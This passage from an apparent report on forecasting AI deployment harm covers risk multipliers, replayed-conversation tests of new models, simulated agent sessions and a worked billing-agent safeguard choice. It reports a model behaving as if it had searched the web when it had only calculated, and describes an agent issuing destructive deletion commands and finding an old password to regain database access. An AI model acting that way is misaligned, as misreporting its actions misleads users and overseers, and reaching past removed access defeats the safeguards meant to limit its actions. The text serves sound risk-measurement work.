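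In this case the error would not change the conclusion, because all three figures are well under 1.5%, the level that corresponds to 1 billion dollars of added harm a year. A multiplier is therefore adequate for setting a threshold when the result is far from the cutoff.

Modellers could use multipliers for deployment settings as well as release conditions. AISI's results on running time fit this approach quite well, since a larger token budget lengthened the time horizons of weaker and stronger models by similar factors. Supervision fits it badly, because in Anthropic's check of past incidents, automatic review would have stopped most of the actions by Mythos 5 but few of those by the unreleased research model. A single multiplier could not represent its effect on both models.

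Measuring a multiplier on both a weak model and a strong one would reveal this problem. For the four multipliers in the first table, the smallest version of this check adds four estimates to the original nine.

An access multiplier scales every model's hazard by the same number, so it cannot change their order. If one model does more harm than another through a public interface, the formula also ranks it higher for vetted customers, even if the order actually reverses. To compare models under different access terms, the modeller needs a separate estimate for each model under each set of terms.

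### Capability alone, in tests that match deployment

A modeller can also keep capability as the only variable and test models under the same mix of other conditions as in real use. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models. For each release, they took users' conversations with an earlier model, deleted the last response and had the new model write a replacement. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new responses and compared these rates with those observed after release.

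Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than simply assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially.

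The largest error came from the test environment. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the system the model runs in, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Matching what users ask was therefore easier than matching the software and tools around the model. The forecasts also left out business customers and coding agents, the deployments with the broadest affordances.

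Agents are harder to test in this way, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to the network. A judge model then compared real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

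*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a similar comparison. It takes the first request from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, has an auditing model re-create the rest, and has a judge try to pick the real session. But all 50 sessions came from fellows on one AI safety research programme, and each stops before the user's second message. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one response per conversation. Neither method would reproduce an agent that has kept notes for a year, so persistence is the hardest variable to match.

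Rare harms are also easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is a form of the reweighting that Baker used on earthquake recordings. They warn that this would not help if a new model has tools that no past conversation led it to use.

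Matched tests are good enough for estimating total losses across many customers, or for checking whether a new model in the same product will behave worse than the last one, but not for pricing one customer's insurance. Their results also go out of date when a developer changes a default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. A developer can detect both problems by measuring the real rates after release and grouping the forecast errors by tool access and running time. If the errors are concentrated among agents with broad access, the hazard model should include access as a variable.

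A safety threshold should specify fixed conditions instead of typical ones, because a model that is harmless in ordinary use may be dangerous when someone spends more on running it. Anterola and colleagues propose stricter safeguards for any model that can complete The Last Ones with 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools. They fix the number of tokens because a model that fails with 100 million may succeed with more.

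Their rule also depends heavily on the number of attempts. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success puts it above zero. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would therefore cross the threshold in 40% of tests with 10 attempts and in 92% of tests with 50. Anterola and colleagues say testers should fix the number of attempts in advance, and this calculation shows that companies would also all have to use the same number.

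### A choice for the billing agent

Suppose the software company is about to replace the model in its live billing agent, going from a 12-hour time horizon to a 24-hour one. As a safeguard, it could require an engineer to approve every deletion of customer records, or it could take away the agent's database password and have engineers do the database work. Either safeguard would cost 50,000 dollars a year in engineers' time, and losing the records would cost 5 million dollars.

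A composite index is little help here. Payment records are probably regulated data, which scores a 3 on ARC, so the agent would be in the top tier whether or not deletions require approval. Narayanan and Nagaraj's score would not change when the company installs the stronger model. Matched tests would give the average risk for all customers' agents, which doesn't show what either safeguard would do for this agent.

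The company therefore uses three deployment profiles. The table gives invented estimates of the yearly chance of losing the records.

| Profile | 12-hour model | 24-hour model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Password, deletions without approval (current) | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Password, engineer approves deletions | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| No password | 0.0005 | 0.008 |

With the current model, the expected loss is $35,000 a year, so neither safeguard is worth $50,000 unless the company could not survive the loss. With the stronger model, the expected loss rises to $100,000. Approval would cut it by $85,000 and removing the password would cut it by $60,000, so approval is the better choice.

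Using one multiplier per safeguard would have led to the wrong choice for the stronger model. Approval cuts the risk about sevenfold for both models, so a multiplier works for it. Removing the password cuts the risk 14-fold for the current model but only 2.5-fold for the stronger one, which is better at finding an old copy of the password in a forgotten file. A company that measured both multipliers on its current model would choose removing the password over approval, expecting it to save about 93,000 dollars a year.

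The profiles need only six estimates. Real losses would take decades to accumulate, so the company can't check the estimates against them, but it can test them on a copy of the billing service with fake records. In the earlier breakdown of this accident, the agent responded to a confusing situation with a destructive command 5% of the time. If the other steps stay the same, a yearly risk of 0.020 implies that the stronger model would do so about 15% of the time. The company could stage 200 confusing situations for each model and expect about 10 destructive commands from the current model and 30 from its replacement. If the two models are equally careful, it can save the 50,000 dollars. A second set of runs, with an old password left in a configuration file, would test the bottom row.
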